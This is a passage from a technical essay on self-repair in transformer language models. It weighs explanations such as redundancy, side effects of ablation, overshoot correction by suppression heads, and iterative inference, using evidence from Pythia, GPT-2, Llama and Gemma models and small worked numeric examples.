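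Larger updates should break components more often, so under this conjecture self-repair should build up while the learning rate is high. The conjecture also fits the size pattern in Pythia, where the smaller models had higher learning rates and repaired more of the matched damage. But those models also had more training per parameter and mostly fewer layers, so the learning rate may not be the cause. The ten runs of Pythia-410M may offer a better comparison because two had loss spikes that disrupted their agreement circuits. If breakdowns lead to self-repair, those two runs should repair more damage than the other eight.

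A related idea is that noise steers training toward flat minima, where small errors in the weights do little harm, and that flat minima contain more redundancy. The second half of this idea is not always true, even for the two-path network. At a perfect fit, small independent errors in the weights raise the average loss in proportion to the total curvature, meaning the sum of the curvatures along each weight. For two possible splits, this total is:

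| Form of each path | Split 0.5 and 0.5 | Split 0.909 and 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| A single weight | 2 | 2 |
| A product of two equal weights | 2 | 2 |
| A product of three equal weights | 2.38 | 2.76 |

With one or two weights per path, every split of the work between paths is equally flat, so a preference for flat minima would not make the split more even. With three weights per path, an even split is flatter than an uneven one.

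Noise in the paths' outputs has a more consistent effect. If each output varies by a random proportion with variance s², independently of the other, the average squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + s²(a² + b²)

When a and b add up to 1, the second term is 0.50s² for an even split and 0.83s² for a split of 0.909 and 0.091. Dropping whole paths at random adds this kind of noise, so it would push the network toward sharing work between paths, whatever form the paths take.

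These results are exact for two paths whose outputs add up to a single number, but they don't establish what happens in a transformer. They concern redundancy, not self-repair, because neither path changes its output when the other is removed.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link higher learning rates to flatter minima, which gives some support to the first half of the idea. But they measured rounding error, which can fall without any increase in redundancy or self-repair.

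### Side effects of ablation

The ablation itself produces some self-repair, so training need not explain it. Rescaling by the final normalization is the clearest case, and Rushing and Nanda suspect there are others. An ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce. Training never shaped how later components behave in such a state, so they may help or harm the prediction by accident.

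Repair of this kind should depend on the ablation method and should mostly disappear when experimenters keep activations close to normal. It need not vary with model size or training time, but it could create an apparent trend if the same ablation pushed some models further from their normal states than others.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small don't fit this explanation well. Gong and colleagues turned the name-movers down in steps and measured how much logit difference the model lost at each step when they ablated a backup head. The average loss was 0.047 with the name-movers at full strength, and it rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as the name-movers were turned down by a quarter at a time. Randomly chosen heads at a similar depth showed no such increase. The backups already mattered more after the first reduction, when the network was still fairly close to its normal state.

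*Every Ablation Is a Dose* provides similar evidence from the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experimenters moved the main true-or-false signal between its values for a true statement and a matching false one, which kept it within its natural range. They fitted a straight line to each unit's response at three settings. The line predicted the response at settings in between with a median error of 9% of the unit's response range.

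Units whose input weights lined up more closely with the main signal tended to respond more strongly to damage, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. That alignment predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it doesn't isolate the response to damage. Still, these units were already responding to the main signal before anyone intervened, so an account of training needs to explain why some parts learn to oppose others.

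McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible explanation. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, so removing one signal also removes its interference with others. They don't work out whether this would produce repair.

### Correcting an overshoot

Some parts may learn to oppose others because earlier layers raise the answer's score too much. A suppression head that subtracts the excess improves the intact model's predictions, and it is only a side effect that the head suppresses less after an ablation.

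*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* suggests that repair through suppression is weaker in the larger Pythia models because they form the answer in a more specialized way and so overshoot less. On the IOI task, the two copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, or 25%, at 410M, but by only 0.2, or 5%, at 12B. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, releasing this suppression left about 27% of the deficit unrepaired at 410M and nearly 90% at 12B.

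If this is right, suppression should grow during training when overshoot grows and level off when overshoot levels off. The two broadly followed this pattern across checkpoints, but as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody manipulated either one.

The correlation is also partly built into the measure. If the middle layers bring the logit difference to 5 and late suppression heads subtract 1, the overshoot is 1 regardless of why those heads learned to suppress. The middle layers might have learned to reach 5 because later heads subtract 1.

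One could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the suppression heads switched off throughout training, as Singh and colleagues did with induction heads. If the middle layers still reached 5, the excess would not depend on the suppression. If they stopped at 4, the excess and the suppression probably develop together.

Cancellation between neighbouring layers may have a similar origin. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, they counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers wrote in clearly opposite directions at each token. The average was 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The count was zero at the marker that opens a text, where there is no context, and rose by about one for every thousand tokens of context.

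This pattern suggests that cancellation is useful in the intact model, although it is also only a correlation. Patrawala and colleagues point out that the efficiency of cancellation remains a puzzle, because if the very next layer reverses a signal, only one layer can use it.

Overshoot correction can explain repair through weaker suppression, but it doesn't explain why other heads add more support for the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten main retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and heads and MLP layers outside the suppression group accounted for 0.51.

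### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation that also covers added support. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If an early head fails to correct an error, the error remains, and a later head that can make the same correction may do so instead.

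A second example shows how this produces self-repair. The target is 1, the first part supplies 0.8, and the second part supplies half of whatever is missing.

| | First part | Second part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First part ablated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ablation removes 0.8, but the output falls by only 0.4 because the second part, following the same rule as before, restores the other 0.4.

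Training could favour such a rule without any failures, provided that the first part's contribution varies. If the first part supplied 0.8 on some sentences and 0.3 on others, a second part that added more when the first supplied less would lead to better predictions than one that always added the same amount. It could also respond to an ablation, which would affect it much like a sentence on which the first part contributed nothing. If the first part supplied 0.8 every time, a second part that always added 0.1 would do equally well in training, but it would restore nothing after an ablation.

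The illustration also shows how closely this account is related to overshoot correction. The second part's rule is

second part = 0.5 − 0.5 × first part

If the constant were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the second part would contribute −0.2 in the intact network and +0.2 after the ablation, changing from opposing the output to supporting it. It would still restore half of the loss. The share restored depends only on the slope, so we can't tell from a straight-line response which account is right. Some real neurons change sign in this way. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +3.9 when the experimenters pushed the main signal far enough toward the opposite verdict.

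If every later layer corrected half of the remaining error, one layer would restore 50% of the deficit, two 75% and three 87.5%, so deeper models should repair more. In the matched ablation, however, the 16-layer Pythia-1B restored the entire deficit and the 36-layer Pythia-12B restored about a third of it. Layers in deeper models may each correct less, or they may do more specialized work. Repeated halving also can't restore more than the whole deficit, as the three smallest models in that comparison did. Under this explanation, repair would increase later in training only if later layers were still learning to correct the errors that earlier ones leave.

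Rushing and Nanda's evidence comes from fully trained models. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. Some heads, which they called self-repressing, then wrote less toward the right answer. For head (21,1) in GPT-2 medium, the reduction was proportional to the amount added, which they varied from one to five times the head's normal output. Other heads, which they called self-reinforcing, wrote more, and some seemed to combine the two behaviors. The experiment therefore supports iterative inference for only some heads.

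In another experiment, the IOI backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. This drastic intervention amounts to removing all the layers in between, but it suggests that the backups can do the name-movers' job and that something in those layers normally makes them do less of it. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names without any intervention, so "backup" may describe their role in the IOI task better than their behavior in general.

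The main evidence against the hypothesis is that networks don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. The IOI circuit is also hard to see as a series of small improvements to one prediction, because some of its heads only prepare information for other heads.

The way self-repair is measured may explain why none appears for previous-token heads. These heads work through induction heads in later layers, and the self-repair formula doesn't cover such indirect effects. Singh and colleagues did find redundancy among previous-token heads in their small model, where each of three was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy.

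Induction heads write to the output themselves, so the absence of repair is more informative for them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may rely on these heads to do their basic job on every prompt. In the illustration, the first part would always supply 0.8, so training would not teach later parts to respond. Parallel learning could also contribute, since several induction heads may already share the work when one is lost.
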